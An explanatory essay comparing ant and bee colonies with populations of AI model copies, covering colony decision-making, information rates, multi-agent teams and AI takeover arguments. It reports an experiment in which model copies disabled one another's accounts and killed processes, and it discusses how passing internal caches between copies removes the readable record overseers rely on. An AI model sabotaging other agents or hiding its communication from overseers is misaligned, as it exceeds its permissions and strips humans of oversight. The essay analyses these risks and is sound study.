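# How populations of AI model copies differ from insect colonies

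## Insect colonies, AI copies and the argument that compares them

Ants, termites, honeybees and some wasps live in colonies, groups in which one or a few queens reproduce and the workers mostly do not. Each worker has a tiny brain and no grasp of what the colony is doing, yet colonies build large nests, find and defend food, and crowd other insects out of many habitats. AI companies now train a single model and run many copies of it at once, and some of those copies work together on one job, a little like workers in a colony.

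People who worry about AI and people who think the worry is overdone have both used ants to support their arguments. Some argue that ants show power has little to do with intelligence, so very intelligent machines are less of a threat than they sound. Others argue that numbers and organization can make even unintelligent creatures powerful, so a well-organized mass of intelligent machines is more of a threat than a single one. Which argument is better depends on what an ant colony and a population of AI copies have in common.

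### How an ant colony works

Despite her title, an ant queen does little except lay eggs. A leafcutter queen may live for decades and produce as many as 200 million offspring, according to Noema's *One Day Robots May Be As Smart As Ants*. The workers, her daughters, dig, forage, feed the larvae and fight without orders from anyone. *The Ecology of Collective Behavior* (Gordon, 2014) explains that all ant species function without central control. Wasps do too, and Amii's *What wasps can teach us about artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts them with a building site, where a foreman directs the crew.

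Desert harvester ant colonies match their foraging to the food supply without any ant directing the work or measuring the supply. The ants eat seeds scattered by wind and floods, and one ant can carry a seed home alone. Foragers lose water, which the colony recovers from fats in the seeds, so a trip that finds nothing is a net loss. *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) describes how foragers waiting in the nest respond to ants returning with food. The rate of brief touches between their antennae determines whether they go out. When seeds are plentiful, foragers find them quickly and return sooner, so the touches become more frequent and more ants leave. When seeds are scarce, the touches become less frequent and most ants stay in the nest.

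Food that lies in patches favors another method, the chemical trail. A scout that finds food lays one on its way back to the nest. Other ants follow it, and each one that carries food home adds to it, so a good find attracts more ants. Once the food runs out, the ants stop adding to the trail and the scent fades. Biologists use the word stigmergy for this kind of coordination, in which individuals act on traces that others have left in their shared surroundings. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites build, each responding to the mud that others have already put down.

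Neither method needs a plan. *Resource redistribution in polydomous ant nest networks*, which discusses wood ants whose colonies spread over several nests, notes that army ant raids, the choice of a new nest site and the honeybee's comb also arise from members reacting to one another. Colony life is ecologically successful. Ants live in every land biome outside the polar regions, and *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) reports an estimate of 20 quadrillion ants, with a total mass about a fifth of humanity's. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that termites, whose colonies have a king as well as a queen, make up about 40% of the mass of insects, mites and other arthropods in the soil.

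### What a population of AI copies is

A language model's behavior comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model responds as its makers want. After training, the weights are in effect a file. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can load it many times, and each running instance is a copy. Copies of one model have the same weights but different inputs. A copy's input is called its context and consists of instructions, messages and working notes. If one copy has a student's essay in its context and another has a company's accounts, that difference alone will make them behave differently.

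A copy that answers a question in a chat window does little more than produce text. A copy with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, can take many steps toward a task, which makes it an agent. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, attributes all differences between agents to their context, their scaffolding (the ordinary software that feeds them inputs and carries out their actions) and the underlying model. Agents with the same model and scaffolding therefore differ only in context.

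Copies of a model do not automatically share their contexts, so what one copy has just read must be sent to the others before they can use it. Groups of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single agent on an equivalent task, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*. The extra tokens go to duplicated context, messages and summaries. Even so, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had all put several copies to work on one problem by August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025).

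Some of these teams coordinate much as ants do. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a large program in early 2026 with no agent in charge. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that tracked changes to the folder forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged its work into the common code and removed the file. Then a new session started with an empty context and had to work out the state of the project from the code and from progress notes left by earlier sessions. Coordinating through shared files in this way is close to what Grassé called stigmergy in termites, which coordinate through the mud they deposit.

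*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a larger team that had a lead agent. Its 1,000 agents each ran on a separate virtual machine without internet access, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. Anthropic's staff made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. The staff also chose the problem, listed the statements to prove and had the software remind the lead 19 times how much time remained. Central command in an AI population is therefore a design choice. Whoever runs the hardware can add a lead agent or leave it out, start more copies, or stop them all, while nobody has that control over a wild ant colony.

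It is not obvious how many AIs such a team contains. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, considers counting each conversation as an individual, or everything that runs on the same weights, or a whole family of successive models under one name. The title refers to a grove in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks on a single root system, which one can count as 47,000 trees or as one organism. In a comparison with ants, each running copy naturally corresponds to a worker, and all the copies of one model make up the population. This population need not be a team, though, since thousands of copies may be answering different people's questions at the same time with no contact among them, whereas the ants in a colony share nests and food.

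### The argument from ants

Behind the talk of ants stands an older argument about species. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a research group's list of reasons to think that AI could end humanity or its control over its own future, gives it in four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because human abilities in thinking and coordination are superior.
2. So if another "species" with better abilities appears, it will dominate humans in the same way.
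3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the worry the gorilla problem, because the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, their more intelligent relatives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the intuition but grants that the logic is far from conclusive. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* includes both views.

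One weakness in the argument is its first step, that intelligence brings dominance. This mostly doesn't hold among other animals. Elephants are intelligent but not dominant, and Grace (2022) observes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that they have not in any sense won out over gnats. Ants dominate many habitats, though no single ant is intelligent.

Ants became dominant without intelligent individuals, a fact that can be read as either reassuring or alarming about AI. On the reassuring reading, dominance does not track individual intelligence, so the prospect of AI systems more intelligent than people is weaker evidence than it seemed that those systems will gain power. On the alarming reading, ants succeeded through numbers and coordination, which AI copies can also have. Because each copy is also intelligent, a population of them would have what made ants successful plus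 something that ants lack.

Whether ants are a counterexample depends on how the first step is worded. The four-step version above counts coordination among the abilities that made humans dominant, so ants, which coordinate very well, hardly contradict it. The *Second species argument* page credits cognitive abilities alone, and ants are a real counterexample to that version. They refute the claim that individual brainpower is the only way to become dominant, but leave open how much brainpower helps a group that is already well organized.

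The two readings can both be partly right. Grace holds a version of each, though she doesn't use the ant comparison. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what other people discovered and saved up, and from the number of people he can coordinate with. That counts against the idea that one very intelligent machine would quickly overpower a society. But Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating, so they could still threaten a society in another way. The idea that software might organize itself like insects dates back at least to Shulman's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

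The word "dominate" also needs care. Ants are abundant, and they take resources from rivals. Gordon writes that in tropical forests, whichever colony first has more ants at a food source is likely to keep it. This is power in the ordinary sense of being able to get and keep resources and influence over what happens, including against opposition. But the ants' opponents are mostly other insects, and a person with a shovel can still destroy a nest. People who worry about AI and power are thinking of humanity as the opponent.

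### Ability, cohesion and disposition

To say that a group is "able to seek power" runs together three things that can come apart.

A group's ability is what it could achieve if its members tried. It grows with the members' skill, their number and how well they combine their work. Grace treats much of this as a question of quantity. She writes that AI systems that together amounted to slightly more than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems equivalent to a million present-day civilizations probably could.

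Cohesion is the degree to which the members act toward the same ends. Copies of a model can lack it, despite having identical weights, when their instructions differ. In one experiment, Anthropic started three instances of the same model and told each to translate the same piece of software into a different programming language, without mentioning the other instances. The instances disabled one another's accounts and killed one another's processes. More capable models were not reliably better at settling the conflict, and some locked the others out before making peace.

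Disposition is whether the members would act to gain power. Power-seeking requires both the ability and the disposition. A chess program that could beat every living player still has no disposition to seek power. Besides the total amount of AI labor, Grace asks how much of it goes toward the systems' own goals rather than the ones people set, and how much of that goes toward taking over. In ants, natural selection has largely determined the disposition, because colonies that won food and territory tended to leave more daughter colonies. In AI copies, it depends on training and instructions, and a team of a thousand may be highly capable and work closely together without any tendency to go beyond its task.

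The success of ants is mainly evidence of what groups can do when they are already highly cohesive. Someone who concludes from ants' dominance that AI copies will seek power has assumed that the copies are cohesive and disposed to seek it. The reassuring reading also has a gap, because even if intelligence mattered little to ants, that would not make a group of AI copies less cohesive or less inclined to seek power.

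### What a difference does to an analogy

A difference between AI copies and insect colonies matters to the analogy when it bears on why the colonies turned out as they did. Such a difference may weaken the analogy, strengthen it or reverse its conclusion. Pointing out that AI copies are not ants isn't enough to judge the analogy, since any two things differ.

Another argument about ants is that a vastly superior AI would not trade with humans, because humans do not trade with ants. An essay by AI Impacts estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for around $5 a day, cheaper than human sweeping, and argues that no such deal exists because people cannot communicate with ants. People and AI systems can communicate, which at least weakens the analogy. If communication was the *only* obstacle, the ant case is instead a reason to expect trade wherever both sides can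 communicate and have something to offer. But if AI could build machines that do every human job for less than it costs to feed a human, people would have less to offer AI than ants now have to offer people, which would strengthen the original argument.

Several differences between colonies and AI populations touch the reasons for the ants' success in this way:

- What one member can do alone. A lone worker ant achieves little, while a single copy can carry out long and difficult tasks.
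- How information and learning pass between members, through scents and touches in one case and through text, shared files and new weights in the other.
- How new members come into being, and what limits their number. A queen has to lay eggs and workers have to feed the larvae; an operator needs hardware and electricity.
- Whether the members want the same thing. Ants in a colony are usually close relatives with some conflicts of interest, and copies share all their weights but may have clashing instructions.
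- Which weaknesses the members share, since whatever fools or disables one copy may do the same to all of them.

Some of these differences may make an AI population more capable but less cohesive, or the reverse, so tallying them as points for or against alarm would be a mistake. Large groups of AI agents already exist, and observations of their behavior provide direct evidence to consider alongside the analogy.

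## What one member can do alone

Most insect brains have between 100,000 and a million cells, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, and a honeybee worker has about 810,000 in a brain of roughly one cubic millimeter. Humans have around 86 billion neurons.

A worker ant has a small brain, but she can learn, remember sites she has visited and weigh several features of a nest before accepting it. *A single-cell transcriptomic atlas tracking the neural basis of division of labour* reports that neurons of the learning and memory center make up about 24% of brain cells in the pharaoh ant, compared with 5% in the fruit fly. Still, a worker sees only a small part of what her colony sees, and many of the colony's jobs are too big for her to do alone.

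### How a colony chooses a nest

Biologists have studied one colony decision in unusual detail, the choice of a new home by *Temnothorax* ants. These ants live in rock crevices, in colonies small enough that researchers can tag every worker. When the old nest breaks open, the move goes like this:

1. Scouts leave and search the surroundings.
2. A scout that finds a cavity inspects its size, its darkness and the width of its entrance.
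3. She accepts the site if it is better than her own internal cutoff, which biologists call a threshold. Otherwise she goes on searching.
4. If she accepts, she returns and leads one nestmate to the site, a slow procedure called tandem running. The nestmate makes her own inspection.
5. Ants in the new site judge how crowded it is by how often they meet one another. Once enough of them are there (a quorum), they stop leading nestmates and start carrying them, along with the eggs and larvae. Carrying is three times as fast, and it commits the colony.

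Franks, Stuttard and colleagues (2015), in *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*, recorded quorums of 4 to 18 ants in colonies of 24 to 92 workers.

An ant can follow these steps without comparing two nests. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, tested how much thresholds alone can explain by simulating ants with no memory of earlier sites. On an arbitrary scale, the poor nest had a quality of 4 and the good nest 6. The ants' thresholds varied around an average of 5, and each inspection included a random error. With these settings, an ant accepts the good nest on 76% of visits and the poor one on 24%. An ant that rejects the poor nest keeps searching and will probably find the good one.

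The simulated ants switched between nests much as real ants had in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, the poor nest was 30 cm from the old home and the good one was 120 cm away. Of the ants that first visited the poor nest, 41% later switched to the good one, while only 3% switched the other way, according to the University of Bristol. The whole colony ended up in the better nest, although few ants had gone back and forth between the two. Thresholds also differ from worker to worker, and *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes a simulation in which this variation let the colony choose well without any ant comparing nests directly.

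Colonies can even respond to an average that no ant has calculated. Franks and colleagues offered them a choice between a mediocre nest and one that alternated between good and poor every few minutes. The experimenters made the changing nest good by covering it with a dark filter and poor by removing the filter. When it was good 75% of the time, colonies that moved chose it with a probability of 0.81. The probability fell to 0.48 when it was good half the time and to 0.33 when it was good a quarter of the time. Ants gathered in the nest while it was dark and drifted out while it was bright, so the number inside reflected its quality over time.

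*Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* reports that a single worker is fully capable of choosing the colony's nest if it has timely access to all the options, though workers usually don't. On this account, the group mainly lets ants handle larger problems and gives them few wholly new mental abilities.

### When one ant has too many options

Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, gave single ants and whole colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus* a choice of either two artificial nests, one good and one poor, or eight, four good and four poor. Single ants mostly picked the good nest out of two. With eight, they picked a good one only 50% of the time, no better than chance, according to Science News. Colonies did equally well with two and with eight.

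The colonies did better because each ant had less to do. A lone ant visited many sites and got overwhelmed, while an ant in a colony visited one or two. Her nestmates visited the rest, and the colony combined the ants' judgments through a quorum.

The same division of work affects speed. In a later experiment, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, timed single ants and colonies with either one nest available or two. Single ants took longer with two, which suggests that they were comparing them, while colonies were faster. A colony's scouts assess the sites in parallel, and the colony picks whichever site first gathers enough support, so a second site gives it another chance of finishing early. Accuracy hardly differed on this problem, which was small enough for one ant to handle. Single ants took the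 poor nest in about 16% of the two-nest trials and colonies in about 18%.

Ant workers rarely decide anything away from the colony, and natural selection has not shaped them to live alone, as Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge. A lone worker may therefore have done poorly with eight nests more because the task was unnatural than because of any limit in her brain.

### Moving a load through a maze

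Some problems are too hard for almost any ant working alone. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave ants and people the same puzzle at different sizes in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. They had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The T fits through only after a particular series of turns, and the most obvious first move is wrong. The longhorn crazy ants in the study mistook the load for food and tried to drag it home. The researchers tested single ants, groups of about seven and groups of about 80, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), and scaled the load and the maze to match.

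In *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, Giancotti reports the paper's finding that very few single ants ever solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven solved it roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always did, given enough tries.

The large groups did it without any ant understanding the maze. An ant that has just grabbed the load pulls toward the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. In a small group, each newcomer jerks the load around, so it gets stuck in dead ends. In a group of 80, one ant makes little difference, so the load keeps its direction until it hits a wall, then slides along the wall to an opening. Simulated ants that followed only these rules performed much like the real ones. The steady motion serves as a short-term memory for the group. *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants* (Czaczkes, 2025), a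 commentary on the experiment, locates that memory in the pattern of the ants' interactions.

Popular Science reports that in a follow-up from the same laboratory, groups of nearly every size got through the easy mazes, but larger groups did far better on hard ones. The laboratory has also found that ants divide the labor of moving a large piece of food. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, saw some workers clear debris from the path ahead of the food, and found that a worker could do this without having encountered the food herself.

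People gained much less from working in groups. Working alone, they solved the puzzle in under 13 attempts about 60% of the time, according to Giancotti. Groups that could neither speak nor gesture did so only about 17% of the time, because they quickly agreed on the obvious move, which was usually wrong. Groups that could talk reached about 75%. In the laboratory's own summary, however, the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, the talking groups did about as well as their average member. Even so, Feinerman told Nautilus that one person finds the puzzle easier than a big group of ants does.

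The human results may be a better guide to AI copies than the ant results, because a copy, like a person, can plan a whole solution. When each member can do that, adding another helps less and introduces another plan to reconcile with the rest. However, this evidence comes from a single puzzle, designed to suit both ants and people.

### Do complex colonies have simpler workers?

If a colony does difficult tasks collectively, each worker may need less brain tissue. This would save food, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Anderson and McShea (2001), in *Individual versus social complexity, with particular reference to ant colonies*, reviewed traits that go along with complex insect societies, such as colony size and physical differences among workers. They argued that workers tend to be simpler in more complex colonies.

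The claim has held up only in part. *Complementary brains* (2022) notes that some later studies of wasps, bees and ants found the reverse, with larger brains in more complex societies. Others suggest that a worker who keeps one role for life may do better with a small, highly specialized brain than with a large general one. The pharaoh ant atlas supports this idea, since it found that ants in different roles have different mixes of brain cells. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* questions treating group members as very simple. It points out that physicists have modeled ants as little magnets, although real ants have considerable abilities of their own.

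So "more specialized" fits the evidence better than "simpler". Either way, evolution may have made ant workers less able to manage alone in exchange for a benefit to the colony. AI copies don't face this trade-off, because a copy on a team of a thousand has exactly the same weights and abilities as a copy working alone. An operator might still choose a smaller model for the helpers to save money.

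### A copy that can finish the job

By late 2026, an agent running one of the strongest models could often finish a software task that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such an agent reads the instructions, makes a plan, writes and runs the code, and fixes any errors. In an ant colony, many workers share the equivalent steps, and none of them has the plan.

The agent projects described earlier relied on each copy's ability to do a whole task alone. Each of Anthropic's three instances had a complete translation to do, and each session in Carlini's compiler project carried out its task by itself. A *Temnothorax* scout also makes a complete judgment about the nest she visits, but she can't move the colony there on her own.

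What, then, do more copies add? Suppose one copy succeeds at a task with probability p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If n copies try independently, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

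| One copy's chance of success | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 97% | over 99.9% |

The 97% figure holds only if the copies fail independently and someone can recognize the right answer. Copies with the same weights tend to fail on the same cases, so the actual figure is lower. Someone can recognize the right answer if it is a program that must pass a set of tests or a proof that software can check, but not if it is a forecast about next year.

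Without such a check, repeated attempts can even mislead. If 11 copies vote on a yes-or-no question that each answers correctly with probability 0.3, at least one is right 98% of the time, but the majority is right only about 8% of the time. Voting helps when each voter is right more often than wrong, as with the simulated ants that accepted a good nest on 76% of visits and a poor one on 24%.

Ants and AI copies differ in the top row of the table. If one member has no chance of succeeding alone, repeated attempts don't help, however large n becomes. A lone ant cannot drag home a piece of food many times her size, and a thousand ants that each tried alone would all fail too. To move it, they have to pull at the same time and respond to one another's pulling. In the maze, a single ant had a small chance of success, since a few did get through. But the groups of 80 did much better than 80 separate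 attempts would have, because they moved the load in a way that no single ant did.

Copies of a capable model can gain by trying the same task separately. They can also split a job, so that ten of them search ten parts of a large archive at once, or one can check another's work. Mostly this increases speed and coverage and reduces mistakes on tasks that one copy could have done eventually. The exceptions, which resemble the eight nests, are jobs that involve more material than fits in one copy's context or have a deadline that one copy can't meet. Even so, a single copy that keeps good notes can get through a lot of material in sequence.

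Ants gain enormously from working in groups partly because a single ant can do so little alone, so the size of their gain is a poor estimate of what AI copies would gain from working together. The copies' total ability could still be far greater than an ant colony's, since any gain would add to what each copy can already do.

Ants also lose more ability than AI copies do when their group breaks up. When 80 ants are scattered around a maze, almost none of them can solve it. A worker separated from her colony usually can't found a new one, because laying eggs is the queen's job. A single AI copy keeps all of its skill. If it has the right access, it can continue the task, start more copies, or pick up unfinished work from saved files, as each new session in Carlini's project did. It can also act against the other copies, as Anthropic's instances did when they locked one another out. Anyone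 who wants to limit what a population of copies can do therefore has to consider what each copy can access, as well as how the copies communicate.

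## How information and learning pass between members

A scout ant that finds food helps her colony little until other ants know where to go. Ants and bees pass on such news through scent, touch and movement, and biologists have measured some of these signals in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, such as left or right. Text can also be measured in bits, which allows a rough comparison between an ant's signals to her nestmates and an AI copy's messages to another copy. Sharing information is different from sharing skill, because an ant can know where food is without being a good forager. AI developers can spread a skill in ways that have no counterpart in a colony.

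### Trails, tandem runs and dances

Any ant that comes across a scent trail can use it, but she learns only a path and roughly how many ants have used it lately. In a tandem run, a *Temnothorax* scout leads a single nestmate to a new nest. The leader walks a short, straight stretch and waits while the follower moves about more variably, perhaps memorizing landmarks. When the follower touches her, the leader walks on. Termites also run in tandem, but the leader has no nest site to show. *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* contrasts the ants' runs with those of termites, which only keep a newly formed couple from losing each other.

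Tandem running was the first animal behavior to meet all the criteria for teaching, according to *Robotic communication with ants*. One criterion is that teaching must set the teacher back, and a leading ant loses time. Schultheiss, Raderschall and Narendra (2015), in *Follower ants in a tandem pair are not always naïve*, found that followers of an Australian species moved at about half the speed of ants walking alone. When the researchers removed the leaders, many followers still reached the feeding trees, so some apparently knew the way already. *Characterization of recruitment through tandem running in an Indian queenless ant* reports that 217 of 243 runs reached the new nest, so the method is reliable in at least that species. However, it spreads information slowly. If every ant that knows a route leads one other ant each round, the number who know it doubles each time, and a single scout's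 discovery takes seven rounds to reach 80 ants.

Ryabko and Reznikova measured a faster kind of briefing, in which a scout touches antennae with several foragers and then stays behind. Their review, *The use of ideas of Information Theory for studying "language" and intelligence in ants* (2009), describes a maze called a binary tree, which forks up to six times. A coin toss at each fork decided which end point held syrup. Six forks lead to 2^6 = 64 end points, so a forager needs six bits to pick the right one. Each trial went like this:

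1. The experimenters placed a scout on the syrup, let her eat and let her walk home.
2. They replaced the maze with a fresh one that held only water, so neither a scent trail nor the smell of syrup could help.
3. The scout touched antennae with the foragers of her own team while the experimenters timed the contact.
4. They isolated the scout, and the foragers searched without her.

Across 338 trials, the teams went straight to the right end point far more often than chance would allow. Contact time rose with the number of forks, following *t* = *ai* + *b*, where *t* is the contact time in minutes, *i* is the number of forks and *b* is a constant for everything else the ants might communicate. The fitted value of *a* was 0.738 for one species and 1.094 for the other. The review labels these values bits per minute, but in this equation *a* has to be minutes per bit, and *Information Theory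 Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour* (Reznikova, 2023) defines it that way. The two species then transmit about 1.4 and 0.9 bits a minute, though either reading gives a rate close to one bit a minute.

Of around 15,000 ant species, Reznikova credits only a few species of red wood ants with even this system of scouts and fixed teams. The skill also varies within a colony. All the active scouts coped with two forks, but only one or two coped with six. *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* also treats the maze results cautiously, because the experiments include no direct evidence of what the scout memorized or what the foragers received.

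Contacts between other ants may carry less information. *Limits on reliable information flows through stochastic populations* reports that in filmed encounters between desert ants, a stationary ant reacted differently to ants moving slowly, at medium speed or fast. Three distinguishable messages can convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per contact, and noise in the ants' reactions lowers that.

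The honeybee's waggle dance conveys both the direction and the distance of food. A forager back from a good site runs forward on the comb while shaking her body, then circles back and repeats the run, sometimes dozens of times. On the vertical comb, the angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun. The run's duration indicates the distance. A human who knows the code can also work out the compass direction, as *Honey bees communicate distance via non-linear waggle duration functions* notes.

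Schürch and Ratnieks (2015), in *The spatial information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, calculated how much a dance reduces a follower's uncertainty. For distance, they assumed that any value up to 14 km was equally likely before the dance. In one-meter steps, that is an uncertainty of log₂ 14,000, or 13.8 bits. Because dances are imprecise, a follower who has watched one can place the food only within a spread of roughly 150 meters either side of the best estimate, which leaves about 9.3 bits. The dance therefore supplies 4.5 bits about distance. The same method gives 2.9 bits about direction, and a calculation on a map grid gives about 7.3 bits for the two together, enough to single out one of about 160 equal patches of land. The result depends on what the follower already knows. If she knows that food is never more than 7 km away, the dance supplies about one bit less.

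### Text between copies

A message from one AI copy to another consists of tokens. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second sends at most about 1,660 bits a second. Large models can write this fast. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running models, reported about 113 tokens a second for a single stream of text from Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, and about 423 when a small model drafted tokens for the large one to check.

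At those ceilings, a copy writes as much information in one second as a red wood ant passes to her team in about 28 hours of uninterrupted contact, and a bee's whole dance carries less information than half a token. Real text carries much less than the ceiling because a reader can often guess the next word. But the figures don't account for reading, which a model does much faster than writing because it processes all the input tokens in parallel. Any number of copies can also read the same file, whereas each scout in the maze experiments passed information to between one and four foragers.

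A token is not necessarily more useful than a bit passed between ants. A hundred tokens picked at random contain the maximum number of bits but are useless, while four bits from a scout can save a forager most of her search. In a control experiment with four forks, uninformed ants took between 2 and 9 minutes on average to find the food, and ants that had met the scout took 16 to 37 seconds. Schürch and Ratnieks likewise stress that a little information can be very valuable if it is the right information and the receivers know how to react to it. Foragers have evolved to respond to the few messages they get. A copy has to work out from a long message what it should do, and much of what agents write to one another is background that an ant team would not need.

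The bigger difference is in the range of things members can communicate. Ants need 126 different messages to describe every route in a binary tree with up to six forks, but all of these messages are directions to food. If scouts report that a food source is poor, the colony can send fewer ants, but it cannot discuss why the source is poor. Model copies can send each other a proof, a list of passwords or a reason for changing the plan, and they can ask questions when something is unclear.

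### Sending internal states instead of text

Text conveys only a small part of what goes on inside a model. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To choose the next token, the model reduces the last of these lists to a single choice. In the survey *Beyond tokens*, Liu (2026) points out that this step discards the alternatives the model considered and its uncertainty about them, though a longer message can put some of this back into words.

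Copies can share information without putting it into words, because an operator can send the numbers one copy computes internally to another. Operators usually send the attention cache, which saves the model from working through the entire text again for every new word. For each token, every layer stores "keys", which later tokens are matched against, and "values", which the model uses where the match is strong. If a model has 36 layers, and each stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers, the cache holds 73,728 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, they take up about 1.2 million bits, some 70,000 times the most information a token of text can carry.

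Most of those bits are redundant, though, because the model computed the cache from its input and weights, and a second copy given the same input could compute the same cache. Sending a cache between copies mainly saves the work of writing out text and rereading it. It gives the receiver new facts only if the sender has read something the receiver hasn't.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, LatentMAS, built from copies of one model. In one arrangement, the copies acted as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each reasoned in activations and passed its cache to the next, and only the solver wrote any text. On nine sets of test questions, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than a single agent or a team that used text. It also produced at least 70% fewer tokens than the team that used text and ran about four times as fast.

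In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) then tested whether the accuracy depended on the content of the caches. In two situations, they gave the receiving copy a cache from the wrong question and compared its answers.

In the first, the sender had seen four made-up pairs of words and the receiver had to answer a multiple-choice question about them. With the right cache, the main model tested was correct every time. With a cache that lacked the relevant facts, it was correct 23–25% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. When the receiver got a cache from another example, it mostly gave the answer that fitted that example, so it was using what it received.

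In the second situation, the questions came from standard tests of math, science and medicine, and the receiver could read them itself. Swapping the caches made almost no difference. The effect was smaller than 2.8 percentage points in the main group of models, while LatentMAS's developers had reported an average gain over text of 2.8% for this arrangement. On the medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using the wrong question's cache lowered it by 0.4. A well-formed cache seems to have helped the receiver regardless of its contents.

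Direct exchange therefore works and transmits private facts almost perfectly, but so does text. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled comparison in which exchanging internal states matched text but never beat it, and reports that the agents in every deployed system of this kind still communicate in text. So far, the main reasons to send caches instead are speed and computing costs.

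Identical weights matter because copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need to convert them first, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) reports that a model can fail to use another model's cache even when that cache closely resembles its own, and proposes a remedy. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) reported that different models did consistently better when communicating through a trained converter than through text, but when Cheng and colleagues tested the published converter, they detected no transfer of content specific to the question.

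A team of copies that communicates in text leaves a record that anyone can read, and Liu notes that developers use it both to find faults and to review safety. People lose that record when copies exchange caches instead, because a cache is a mass of numbers that people cannot interpret without special tools. Karl von Frisch could decode the bees' dance by watching bees and checking where they flew, but an overseer would learn nothing from watching a stream of caches. The gain over text is small so far, so an operator who wants to supervise a team has good reason to keep it communicating in text.

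### What a colony remembers

An ant that has learned a route can lead another ant along it in a tandem run, but she can't transfer her memory of it, so the follower has to learn the route by walking it. *Differential response by tandem leaders and followers to landmark-rich and landmark-poor environments* discusses a study of one *Temnothorax* species in which followers that later became leaders passed on the route they had been shown in 90% of tandem runs. The article also describes how, when a colony moves nest repeatedly, certain ants become especially successful leaders and form a stable oligarchy that controls the flow of information. Their experience is lost when they die.

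A colony also stores information outside its ants' heads. A trail lasts longer than the trip that produced it, and tunnels and chambers built by one generation of workers channel the movements of the next. But no colony can use a worker's experience to make new workers more skilled at birth. Workers mostly don't reproduce, and even a queen's eggs don't carry what she has learned. Ants' instincts change only over many generations, as colonies with more useful instincts leave more descendants.

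AI developers can spread what a model has learned in four ways. They can copy its weights, train the weights further on the experience of many copies, merge models that have learned different things, or have copies keep notes that others read. These methods differ greatly in speed and in what they transfer.

### Copying weights

Whatever a model learned in training is in its weights, so copying the file copies the skill exactly. The time this takes depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and a fast data-center link transmits 400 gigabits, or 400 billion bits, a second:

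8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 400,000,000,000 = 20 seconds

Measured times are in the same range. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that moving Kimi K2, a model of about a terabyte, to the machines that run it took 7.2 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for an older method and minutes for loading from disk. The fast method is quicker than the single link in the calculation because many machines send different parts of the model at once. The package description of *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), a tool for the same job, gives about 20 seconds for updating Kimi K2 across thousands of processors.

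A skill trained into an AI model can be in use on thousands of machines within a minute after training ends. A human surgeon needs years to train one successor, and an ant can't teach another ant anything beyond a route.

What a copy has learned since training exists only in its context, not in its weights. An operator can copy the context too. If ten new copies start with the first copy's context, they have everything it had to work with, including any half-finished plan. Their contexts then diverge, and combining what the ten have learned is much harder than copying the first context was.

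### Training on pooled experience

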